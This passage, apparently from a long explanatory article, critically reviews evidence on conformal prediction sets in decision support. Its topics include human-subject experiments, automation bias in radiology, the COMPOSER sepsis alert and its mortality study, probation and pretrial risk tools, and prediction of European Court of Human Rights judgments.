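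People often chose a wrong label even when the set contained the true one. For uncorrupted images, 60% of the wrong answers from people given conformal sets came in cases where the set included the true label.

The experiment also gives limited evidence about how people respond to sets that omit the true label. Each participant saw two hard uncorrupted images, and the sets for 10% of these images lacked the true label, so about 19% of participants would have seen at least one faulty set. But 90% of all participants never chose a label from outside the sets on uncorrupted images. At least roughly half of those who saw a faulty set must therefore have chosen a label from it, even though they were free to search all 1,000 labels and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

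These results don't show how people would cope with a collapse in coverage like the one in the Boston kidney data. The corrupted images were unlike those the model was trained on, but the sets grew large enough to keep most of their coverage.

### Restricting people to the set

If people are bad at judging when to choose a label outside the prediction set, a system could prevent them from doing so. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about noisy images with 16 possible labels. Participants had to choose from the set in the strict version, but could also select "Other" and pick any label in the lenient version. They were more accurate in the strict version at every competitive error level.

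A likely reason is that the classifier was more accurate than people on their own (84.8% compared with 76.0%). Choosing a label outside the set can only help when the set omits the true label, and is otherwise always a mistake. Except on the easiest images, people also did better with smaller sets, provided that the true label was included. The error level that maximizes human accuracy therefore balances the risk of omitting the true label against the difficulty of choosing from a larger set, and there is no reason why it should be 5%.

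The strict version guarantees an error whenever the set omits the true label. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count such an error as harm if the person would have judged the case correctly without the system, and they measure how often this happens. Suppose sets omit the true label in 50 of 1,000 cases, and unaided people would have been right in 30 of those. The harm rate is then 3%, even if the system raises overall accuracy.

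A developer can estimate this rate before deployment from people's unaided answers and the sets the system would have shown. Conformal risk control can then keep the expected rate below a chosen limit. The estimate assumes that removing wrong labels from a set never turns a person's correct answer into a wrong one, which nobody can verify for individual decisions. A weaker assumption about average accuracy can be tested, but it gives only a range for the rate. If unaided people were wrong in 240 of the 1,000 cases and the sets contained the true label in 220 of these, the range would run from 3% to 25%.

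In the experiments, every system that removed any labels caused some harm, and the systems with the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. The method counts all mistakes equally, so it would give the same weight to missing a melanoma as to confusing two harmless growths.

### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Equalized coverage, in which each group has its own threshold, is a common standard of fairness for prediction sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether it makes the sets equally useful for judging people from different groups. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks:

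- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options and four age groups (younger, middle, older and unknown)
- naming a person's occupation from a written biography, with ten options, for women and men
- identifying the emotion in an actor's voice, with eight options, for women and men

For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four arms. One arm got no help. The others got conformal sets with a common threshold, conformal sets with a separate threshold for each group, or "average-k" sets, which are designed to have the lowest error rate for a chosen average size but have no conformal guarantee. The target coverage was 90% for all three kinds of set. Each participant judged 50 cases after 20 practice cases.

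The researchers measured benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with help divided by the odds without it. They then divided the highest group's ratio by the lowest group's, so a result of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Type of set | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
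| | Common threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Threshold per group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | Common threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Threshold per group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| | Common threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Threshold per group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, the gap in benefit between groups was wider with equalized coverage than with a common threshold. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 to 0.91, so participants did slightly worse than with no help. For younger people, it rose from 1.34 to 1.37.

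Set size may explain this. A model that is less accurate for one group tends to have lower coverage there. To raise that coverage, the developer has to add labels to the group's sets, while the sets for easier groups can shrink. People choose more accurately from small sets, especially singletons, so the sets help most with the groups that the model already classified well.

The evidence is only suggestive. The 0.91 was not statistically significant. The ratio of benefits compares the highest group with the lowest, so chance tends to push it above 1, particularly with four age groups. A wider gap also doesn't always mean that the initially worse-served group lost out. In the biography task, equalized coverage raised the odds ratio for women from 1.46 to 1.91 and lowered it for men from 1.63 to 1.44, so both groups still benefited and women gained more than men lost.

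Cresswell and colleagues recommend that developers equalize set sizes or the share of singletons instead. No arm of their trials did this deliberately. The average-k sets for biographies happened to be almost the same size for women and men, yet their ratio of benefits was 1.34. Across all tasks and set types, larger gaps in size tended to go with larger gaps in benefit, but this is a correlation among nine results.

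Equalizing set sizes across groups could also be dangerous in medicine. Without a better model, shortening the sets for a group the model classifies less accurately will remove some true labels. If the model struggles with melanoma on dark skin, shorter sets for those patients would omit more melanomas. Adding labels to other patients' sets instead would make those sets less helpful. A hospital should therefore measure the accuracy of final decisions in each group, since neither coverage nor set size is a reliable substitute.

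### Automation bias among radiologists

All these experiments recruited members of the public online. Comparable randomized trials of conformal sets with doctors, judges or lawyers are hard to find. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases when they used a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. This result is encouraging for lists of diagnoses, but it doesn't isolate the value of a coverage guarantee.

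Research on other AI tools shows that trained doctors can also rely too much on a computer's suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans, and the radiologists didn't know this.

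The three least experienced readers rated the falsely flagged spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 with it. Their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers gave 19 "certainly normal" ratings both with and without the software.

The software also helped readers overall. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 88% to 97%, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The least experienced readers improved most, finding 100% of aneurysms instead of 69%, but they correctly cleared only 66% of patients without aneurysms, down from 81%. The study was small, and this drop was not statistically significant.

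Kim and colleagues tested false alarms, so their results are only indirect evidence about diseases that a prediction set omits. Many of the readers, though, said they assumed the developer had optimised the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. A doctor who sees "95% coverage" on the screen could easily make the same assumption about labels outside the set. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them.

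### What a review process needs

Reviewers need enough time to examine the case as well as the list. Accuracy fell with long sets even when people had no time limit, and a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to settle for the first plausible label. The shorter reading times in the aneurysm study are therefore not a safe basis for cutting staff. If a hospital counts on reviewers to catch omissions, it should allow them as much time as a full reading takes without the system.

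The reviewer should also record a diagnosis before seeing the set. In the aneurysm study, readers had to look at the software's marks first, which may have made it harder to form their own view. None of these experiments compared the two orders, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Recording a diagnosis first also provides the unaided answers needed to estimate how often the system turns a correct judgement into an error.

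The strict system succeeded in a stable task in which the classifier outperformed people, so its success doesn't rule out letting doctors go outside the set. If coverage falls to 25%, as it did for some models on the Boston kidney data, people who must choose from the set can be right in at most 25% of cases. When the set contains only one label, they have no choice. A doctor therefore needs to be able to enter any diagnosis, and rejecting the set shouldn't take more paperwork than accepting it. Given the legal pressure that the radiologists described, the hospital should also make clear that its policy allows doctors to reject the set.

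Finally, the hospital has to measure how reviewers perform when the set is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this because few sets are wrong, so a large difference in safety changes it only slightly. Suppose coverage is 95% and reviewers choose correctly in 98% of cases where the set contains the true label. If they never recover an omitted label, their overall accuracy is 93.1%. If they recover half of them, it is 95.6%.

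Estimating the recovery rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 cases whose sets omit the true label. At 95% coverage, finding that many takes about 2,000 randomly chosen cases, so a hospital can save effort by selecting them from old cases with verified diagnoses. Reviewers could become more cautious than usual if a test consisted mostly of such cases, so it is better to mix a few of them into ordinary work.

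Any estimate of the system's safety should include this result. If the sets omit the disease for 10% of sick patients and reviewers catch 30% of these omissions, at least 7% of sick patients still go undiagnosed.

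## Has a conformal system made patients safer in a hospital?

Experiments with reviewers measure how well people answer, but not whether fewer patients die. One system that uses conformal prediction, COMPOSER, has been studied for its effect on deaths. It predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. After UC San Diego Health introduced it in two emergency departments in December 2022, mortality among patients with sepsis was 17% lower than a statistical model had predicted. The study gives weak evidence that COMPOSER saved lives, and almost no evidence that its conformal part contributed.

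### A gate on the inputs

COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient's record is similar enough to the training data for the model to score it. It doesn't show anyone a prediction set.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that collects up to 40 pieces of information about a patient every hour, such as temperature, heart rate, blood tests and age. The system gives old measurements less weight, and a neural network condenses the record into a short list of numbers. A gate then compares this list with two stored collections of examples, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. The less similar a record is to the examples in a collection, the higher its strangeness score.

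For each collection, the gate computes a p-value, the share of examples that are at least as strange as the new record. If either p-value is above 0.05, the record goes on to the predictor, which returns a risk score. Otherwise the system marks the record "indeterminate" and gives no score. Suppose each collection has 1,000 examples, and 30 in the septic collection and 20 in the non-septic collection are at least as strange as the new record. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, so the record is indeterminate.

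At 0.05, the gate would reject at most about 5% of new septic records if they were exchangeable with the stored ones. This would not limit how often the predictor misses sepsis in the records the gate accepts. The 5% limit also doesn't hold in practice, because the developers didn't draw the stored examples at random. They chose them from the training data by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them. In the validation, the gate rejected 6.5% to 13.9% of septic records, depending on the group of patients.

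An indeterminate record doesn't trigger extra review either. Nurses get an alert only when the risk score is above a threshold, so they get none for an indeterminate patient, just as for a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently. They suggest ordering more laboratory tests for some of them, and using a change in the indeterminate rate as a signal to update the model.

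### The 2021 validation

The validation covered 515,720 patients at UC San Diego and Emory University, although the methods section calls them encounters, so some people may appear more than once. The developers trained the model on about 92,000 encounters from San Diego and tested it on the rest. The gate rejected non-septic records about twice as often as septic ones:

| Hourly records marked indeterminate | Septic | Non-septic |
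|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.4–13.9% | 24.6–27.8% |
| Emergency departments | 6.5–9.9% | 13.6–16.1% |

Across all records, the shares were roughly 8% and 20%. A patient has many hourly records, so one rejection seldom prevents an alert. In the median group, the gate rejected every record from the septic period for only 1.1% of septic patients.

The system missed fewer than 10% of septic patients in every group. In Emory's emergency departments, it missed 9.5%, or about 1,370 of 14,454.

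At Emory, COMPOSER raised 85.5% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network in intensive care and 77.9% fewer in the emergency departments. But the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the gate. In intensive care, the plain network raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours and COMPOSER in 9.3%, a difference of about 24 percentage points. The gate rejected about a quarter of non-septic records, so it could account for nearly all of that difference or very little of it, depending on how many of those records would otherwise have caused an alarm.

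The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 3% of the hours in Emory's intensive care data were septic. If the plain network raised false alarms in 33% of the non-septic hours, at most about 9% of its alarms could have been correct, but the paper reports 23%. The two figures must have been counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers also compared COMPOSER with a commercial sepsis alert from Epic, the company that supplies the hospital's electronic records. COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms in San Diego's intensive care units. In the emergency departments, where the hospital later introduced it, the false alarm rates were almost the same, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour. COMPOSER's alarms there came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

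### Mortality before and after

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 septic patients, 5,065 from the 705 days before the model's alert went live and 1,152 from the 145 days after. The alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient with a high score, and it showed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. There were 235 alerts a month on average, and nurses said they would notify a doctor for over half of them.

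There was no control group, so the researchers used a time-series model to estimate what would have happened without the alert.

| | Before | Expected without the alert | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The sepsis bundle is a set of standard steps, such as taking blood cultures and starting antibiotics within three hours. The changes in mortality and bundle use were statistically significant, but the change in intensive care transfers was not. The researchers calculate that 22 more patients survived than expected.

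More than half of that estimate depends on the model's prediction that mortality would have risen. The drop from 10.3% to 9.5% is only about nine patients, and a simple comparison of the two rates gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. Some adjustment is reasonable, because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the model had to estimate the effects of season, long-term trends and several patient characteristics from only 23 months of earlier data, with one complete winter and part of another, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its 95% interval for expected mortality was 9.8% to 13.0%, which only just excludes the observed 9.5%.

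The alert may also have changed which patients counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both. If doctors began treating milder cases that they would previously have missed, mortality among "septic patients" would fall even if the alert saved no lives. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day, though a busy winter could also explain the increase. Severity of illness at the onset of sepsis was similar in the two periods, which is evidence against a large influx of milder cases, but a 10% increase in patients would hardly move the medians that the study reports.

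Both departments started using the alert at the same time, so neither could serve as a control for the other. Boussina and colleagues report no other quality initiatives during the study, but with less than five months of follow-up, they couldn't tell whether the effect would last once the alert was no longer new. Mortality fell significantly at only one site, which EMS1, a news site for emergency medical workers, identifies as the medical center in Hillcrest rather than the one in La Jolla. With so few deaths, chance could produce this difference even if the alert worked equally well at both sites, but the result has not been replicated even within the same health system.

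The study's proposed explanation is that nurses notified doctors, who then gave antibiotics sooner. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, patients whose nurse promised to notify a doctor got antibiotics about 20 hours earlier than those whose nurse closed the alert without replying. But the difference was 19 hours for patients whose treatment was already in progress, and the alert can't have prompted that treatment. Nurses probably responded differently to patients who were visibly ill, and those patients would have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

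Better use of the bundle may not explain the survival gain either. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports that following the federal version of the bundle no longer predicted lower mortality once researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and complexity.

The study also measured outcomes only for patients who had sepsis. It cites earlier work in which about 20% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct. At that rate, about 190 of the 235 monthly alerts would have been false, and the study didn't measure how many led to unnecessary antibiotics.

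### The alert, the training and the gate

Even if the alert did save lives, the study can't show that conformal prediction was the reason, because the hospital introduced the gate together with the risk model, the alert, a chat link to the doctor and months of staff training. Before the launch, a team of doctors also reviewed the system's output in "silent mode", hidden from staff treating patients, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response.

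Studies of sepsis and deterioration alerts with no known conformal component have reported similar benefits. Medical Device Network reports that patients were 18% less likely to die when doctors responded promptly to TREWS, a sepsis alert from Bayesian Health. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) gives the same figure for a system that automatically calls an emergency team when Epic's risk score is high. The TREWS study was not randomized, and *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes the Epic result as an association. These studies may share some of COMPOSER's problems, but they show that a reported reduction of this size doesn't require a conformal gate.

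### COMPOSER since 2024

The newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, keeps the gate and adds a language model that reads clinical notes when the risk score is near the alert threshold. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi et al., 2025) reports a silent-mode test on 754 emergency visits. In that test, 58% of its alerts were correct, compared with 25% for the original. Both versions detected 71% of septic patients.

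The original model therefore produced three false alerts for every correct one, even with its gate. The scoring rule also favoured the new version, which could issue an alert when sepsis was among its five most likely diagnoses, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. The 71% is inflated too, because the test included only visits in which the original model's score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, which left out any septic patient whom the gate had rejected throughout the visit.

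After the hospital switched to the new version in August 2024, the share of alerts that staff answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, according to the conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026). Time to antibiotics did not change significantly. This was another before-and-after comparison, and the abstract includes no mortality results.

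Clairyon, formerly Healcisio, now sells COMPOSER. Aaron Boussina, the first author of the mortality study, founded the company. A June 2026 press release on Business Wire cites the 17% reduction and says that wider use could save another 50,000 lives. That projection depends on a result from one of two sites holding nationally, and published outcome studies from other health systems are hard to find.

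The same is true of any US regulatory clearance for COMPOSER. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that Bayesian Health received the first clearance for continuous AI sepsis monitoring in May 2026 and that many sepsis tools have operated without that kind of review.

### Other conformal systems in medicine

Most other recent clinical work on conformal prediction has not reached patient care. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* calibrated a multiple sclerosis model on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. The model's error rate on test data was close to the chosen level. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, on lung cancer, got as far as a prototype interface.

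*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* used a more demanding test by comparing prediction sets with the labels several experts gave the same image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. None of these results shows whether patients fare better. For sepsis prediction in general, the review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls prospective studies of clinical impact "still scarce".

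### A trial that would isolate the gate

A randomized trial of COMPOSER against usual care would show whether the whole package works. To test the gate alone, a trial would give both groups the same model, alert and training, but switch the gate on for only one. Switching the gate off would increase the number of alerts, which a hospital can reduce more simply by raising the alert threshold. The version without the gate should therefore have a threshold high enough that both versions produce the same number of alerts. If patients still did better with the gate, it would be because the gate suppressed the right alerts more often than a higher threshold did.

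A hospital could get part of the answer without a trial by running the version without the gate in silent mode and counting how many of the alerts the gate suppressed were for patients who turned out to have sepsis.

It would be better for whole departments to switch between versions of the alert than to randomize individual patients. Randomizing patients would be simple, but if fewer false alarms lead nurses to take the remaining alerts more seriously, patients in both groups gain, and the trial could miss this important benefit. Leisman, Deng and colleagues (2024) took the department-wide approach with another sepsis alert, switching every seven days, in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*. Patients should enter the trial on criteria that the alert can't influence, such as their vital signs on arrival. The trial should also record antibiotics given to people without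 sepsis.

Randomization is feasible at UC San Diego. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 66 doctors in the same two departments to receive either prompt, AI-generated feedback on their sepsis care or the usual feedback. Bundle compliance was 83% with the AI-generated feedback and 70% with the usual feedback. Mortality did not differ significantly, but with 301 patients the trial was too small to detect a realistic difference.

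Detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5% with 80% power would take about 4,100 septic patients per group, or nearly three years at the two departments. If the gate caused half of that fall, the trial would need about 15,600 patients per group, or almost 11 years. Switching whole departments between versions would raise these numbers, so a trial with mortality as its main outcome would need many hospitals.

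## What can coverage guarantees support in criminal justice and legal work?

Probation departments have no test for whether someone has committed another crime, comparable to the biopsy or blood culture that often lets a hospital confirm a diagnosis later, so developers of risk tools use recorded arrests instead. Any coverage guarantee then applies to arrests. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people on probation commit a new offence and police arrest 80 of them. If the prediction sets contain only "arrest" for those 80 people and only "no arrest" for the other 920, coverage is 100%, even though 120 people with a "no arrest" set reoffended.

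The gap between arrests and offences can also differ between groups. If 20% of people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates are 10% and 5%. A tool that reproduces these rates perfectly treats people in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, preferred arrests to convictions because most criminal cases end in a negotiated guilty plea, where bargaining tactics and race can affect the result.

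Models that predict court decisions learn what courts decided, which isn't always what the law required. The decision can also depend on who heard the case. Steffek (2026) reports in *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* that adding the type of decision and judges' past patterns to a model of UK employment tribunals raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about five points to 65. A lawyer advising a client on a settlement may well want to know how a particular judge tends to rule, but a forecast based on that tendency gives the judge no reason to decide the case either way.

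### People whose outcomes nobody observes

A court learns whether someone offends after release only if a judge releases them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (Kuchibhotla and Berk, 2021) leaves out people who went to jail, because they had no conduct on probation to measure. That does little harm if a department uses its classifier only for people already on probation. If judges used it to decide who gets probation, it would also score people unlike anyone in the calibration set.

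Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and the sets have 95% coverage among those 700. Coverage for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on what the other 300 would have done if released.

Developers can give more weight to released people who resemble the jailed ones, but this works only if the data include everything that influenced the judges. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who came to court with a job offer and a supportive relative, and police later arrest 10% of them. If the other 40 had been released, 40% of them might have been arrested. The estimate from the data would still be 10% for all 100, and no weighting can correct this because the records are identical.

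Where courts assign cases to judges at random, lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those people provide some of the missing data. Some data will always be missing, because even lenient judges jail some defendants.

### Prediction sets for people on probation

Kuchibhotla and Berk used records of 102,555 people who began probation in a large American city between 2009 and 2013, each followed for two years. They trained a classifier on half of the cases, using 17 inputs such as age and prior arrests, and calibrated it on the other half. In the calibration half, 60% of people had no new arrest, 32% were arrested for a nonviolent crime and 9% for a violent one. In training, they weighted forecasting "no arrest" for someone later arrested for violence as about five times as bad as the reverse error.

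Their method ranks the three outcomes by probability. The most probable outcome gets a score of 1, the next gets the sum of the two lower probabilities, and the least probable gets its own probability. The set includes every outcome whose score reaches the threshold. One person had probabilities of 0.60 for no arrest, 0.24 for a nonviolent arrest and 0.15 for a violent one, which give scores of 1, about 0.40 and 0.15. At 70% coverage the threshold was 0.60, so the set contained only "no arrest". At 95% the threshold was 0.26, so the set also contained "nonviolent arrest".

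| Most probable outcome | Share of people | How often it was wrong | One label at 70% coverage | One label at 95% coverage | All three labels at 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 45% | 19% | 84% | 0% | 20% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 38% | 47% | 72% | 0% | 37% |
| Violent arrest | 17% | 69% | 62% | 0% | 49% |

At 95% coverage, a prediction set contains a single label only if the model gives that label a probability above 74%, which it did for almost nobody. About a third of people got sets with all three labels, which give a probation officer no information.

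At 70% coverage most sets had one label, but many of these were wrong. About 5,560 people got a set containing only "violent arrest". Of the people with this forecast, police arrested 2,751 for a violent crime, so at least half of those sets were wrong. The researchers call a single label a "relatively definitive and defensible assessment of risk", but these figures don't support that description.

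Their second method, localized conformal prediction, largely solves this problem by calibrating separately for each forecast. With this method, nobody with a forecast of violence gets a single label at 70% coverage. But the method can still miss violent crime among people with a forecast of "no arrest". Only 3% of them had a violent arrest, so the sets can omit that outcome for everyone in the group and still reach 95% coverage. At 95% coverage, the threshold for this group was 0.45, which the least probable outcome can never reach. In the paper's examples with this forecast, violent arrest is always the least probable outcome.

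Kuchibhotla and Berk argue that the cases are exchangeable because courts try people independently, but independent cases are exchangeable only if they also come from the same population. Their random split ensures this for the two halves of the data, but not for people sentenced ten years later. The department had also been using an earlier algorithm since 2007 to decide how closely to supervise people, so the arrests in the data may partly reflect those decisions.

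A randomized trial of the earlier algorithm provides better evidence for a decision than any of these coverage figures. It followed 1,559 people whom the algorithm had rated as low risk. Half got ordinary supervision and half got lighter supervision, with each officer handling about 400 people instead of 150. Rearrest rates after a year were effectively the same, and the department adopted lighter supervision for this group. The trial tested the effect of lighter supervision directly, so its result didn't depend on how anyone interpreted a forecast.

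### Fairer risk assessment

Kuchibhotla and Berk also worked on racial fairness, using records of 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing where a magistrate decides whether to release someone after an arrest. Everyone in the data had been released, and the label was whether they were arrested for a violent crime within 21 months.

Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, trained a model only on White defendants, so it could not learn from the way police treat Black people. It still forecast a violent arrest for 41% of Black defendants and 28% of White defendants, although the actual shares were 11% and 7.5%. The Black defendants tended to be younger and to have more prior arrests for violence, and policing may have contributed to those arrests.

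The researchers then weighted the Black defendants' cases to make their inputs resemble those of White defendants. This hardly changed the conformal thresholds, so they concluded that the sets were already fair. But even with equal thresholds, more of the Black defendants' sets will contain "arrest" if the model assigns them higher probabilities of arrest.

The later paper by Berk and colleagues deals with this by changing the inputs themselves. A technique called optimal transport matches the two groups' inputs while changing them as little as possible overall. In the researchers' example, an 18-year-old Black defendant with three robbery arrests might get the values of a 20-year-old White defendant with one. The model then makes its forecast from the new values. With 95% coverage, the sets were:

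| Prediction set | White defendants | Black defendants, exact method | Black defendants, approximation for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "no violent arrest" | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Only "violent arrest" | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The two groups now get similar sets, which is the only kind of fairness that Berk and colleagues claim to achieve. They calibrated the sets on White defendants, so the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to Black defendants' actual arrests. They aim to forecast what would happen if police treated Black defendants as they treat similar White ones, which nobody can observe. If some of the difference in arrests reflects a real difference in violence, the adjusted sets will miss more violence in one group, and nobody can tell from the data how much more.

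Berk and colleagues also set aside whether the forecasts are fair to any individual. They acknowledge that a court might object to the explicit use of race, but argue that the method helps Black defendants without making White defendants worse off.

### A set that contains both outcomes

About four in ten defendants in this study got a set containing both outcomes, which gives a magistrate no reason to release or detain them.

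The cautious rule described earlier, which is to prepare for the worst outcome in the set, would detain everyone whose set includes "violent arrest", or 42% of the White defendants and 46% of the Black defendants. At most 7.5% of the White defendants and 11% of the Black defendants had a violent arrest, so more than three-quarters of these detentions would be unnecessary. A magistrate who starts from a presumption of release would not count the set as evidence against the defendant. This seems the better rule, because the set reflects the model's uncertainty, which shouldn't be a reason to jail someone.

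Berk and colleagues suggest that magistrates could wait for more information. But arraignments are supposed to take place within 48 hours of arrest, so a defendant might spend the wait in jail.

A set containing only "violent arrest" is more dangerous because it looks like a clear answer. Berk and Kuchibhotla write that with 95% coverage, the single label in such a set has a 95% probability of being true, which again misreads coverage as a probability for an individual case. In the later study, such sets made up 3% of the total, less than the 5% error allowance, so every one of them could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Berk and Kuchibhotla also suggest that 80% coverage might justify detention because the odds of a violent crime would be four to one, but the guarantee doesn't support those odds. When their model forecast the more probable outcome, its forecasts of violent arrest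 were wrong more than 80% of the time.

### Predicting human rights judgments

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states, and researchers often use its published judgments to test prediction models. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) used 1,000 of these cases to predict whether the court found at least one violation. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read 200 of the cases, half with a violation and half without. They gave each case a probability and each paragraph of its facts a score, and another system combined the paragraph scores mathematically.

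The coverage target was 90%, and the combined scores reached 91.3% with Claude and 92.1% with GPT-5.5. A set with one label counted as an automatic decision, and a case with both labels in its set went to a lawyer. The last row shows a simple baseline that scores paragraphs by word frequency and combines the scores with the same system. The average set sizes and the final column are derived from the study's triage results.

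| | Coverage | Average set size | Decided automatically | Wrong automatic decisions, as a share of all cases | Error rate among automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 91.2% | 1.49 | 51% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Claude, combined scores | 91.3% | 1.79 | 22% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 90.7% | 1.41 | 59% | 7.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, combined scores | 92.1% | 1.78 | 22% | 4.3% | 20% |
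| Word frequencies, combined scores | 91.1% | 1.41 | 59% | 9.4% | 16% |

Saka considers the combined system safer because fewer wrong decisions escape review. But it makes far fewer automatic decisions, and a larger share of them are wrong. Claude alone would do better if a clerk sent a random selection of its automatic decisions to a lawyer until only 22% of cases were still decided automatically. About 3.1% of all cases would then get a wrong automatic decision, compared with 4.7% for the combined system.

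Some of the figures are inconsistent. No prediction set was empty, so every miss should have led to a wrong automatic decision. But with Claude's combined scores, the miss rate was 8.7% and the rate of wrong automatic decisions was only 4.7%. The triage test left out one of the combining methods, which may explain the difference.

The language models also didn't clearly outperform the baseline at ranking cases. Given one case with a violation and one without, Claude alone ranked them correctly 83% of the time, GPT-5.5 alone 85%, and the combined word-frequency scores 83%. The margins of error overlapped.

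Saka then tuned a system on all 1,000 cases, apparently using only word frequencies, since the language models had been run on just 200. It decided 14% of cases automatically and was right in 96.8% of those. The court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right that often. The untuned version was right in only 85.9% of the cases it decided.

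The tuned system was supposed to keep the error rate below 5% for each outcome. In 46% of the random splits of the data, it failed to do so for "no violation", the rarer outcome and the one a state defending itself would care about most. Each calibration half has only about 51 "no violation" cases, too few to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence even if the system makes no errors on them.

### Facts written after the judgment

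*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same court, let models abstain when their confidence was low. It did not use conformal sets, and in selective prediction "coverage" means the share of cases that a model answers. The task was harder than Saka's because the models had to identify which of 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated.

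Santosh and colleagues trained models on judgments from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on judgments from 2017 to 2019, which is closer to real use than randomly splitting one set of cases. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident on the harder tasks. Running a model many times with random parts switched off measured confidence better than its ordinary probabilities did, but took more computation. The largest model's confidence scores were worse at identifying its errors on rarely violated articles, where a lawyer would also have the fewest precedents to check its predictions against.

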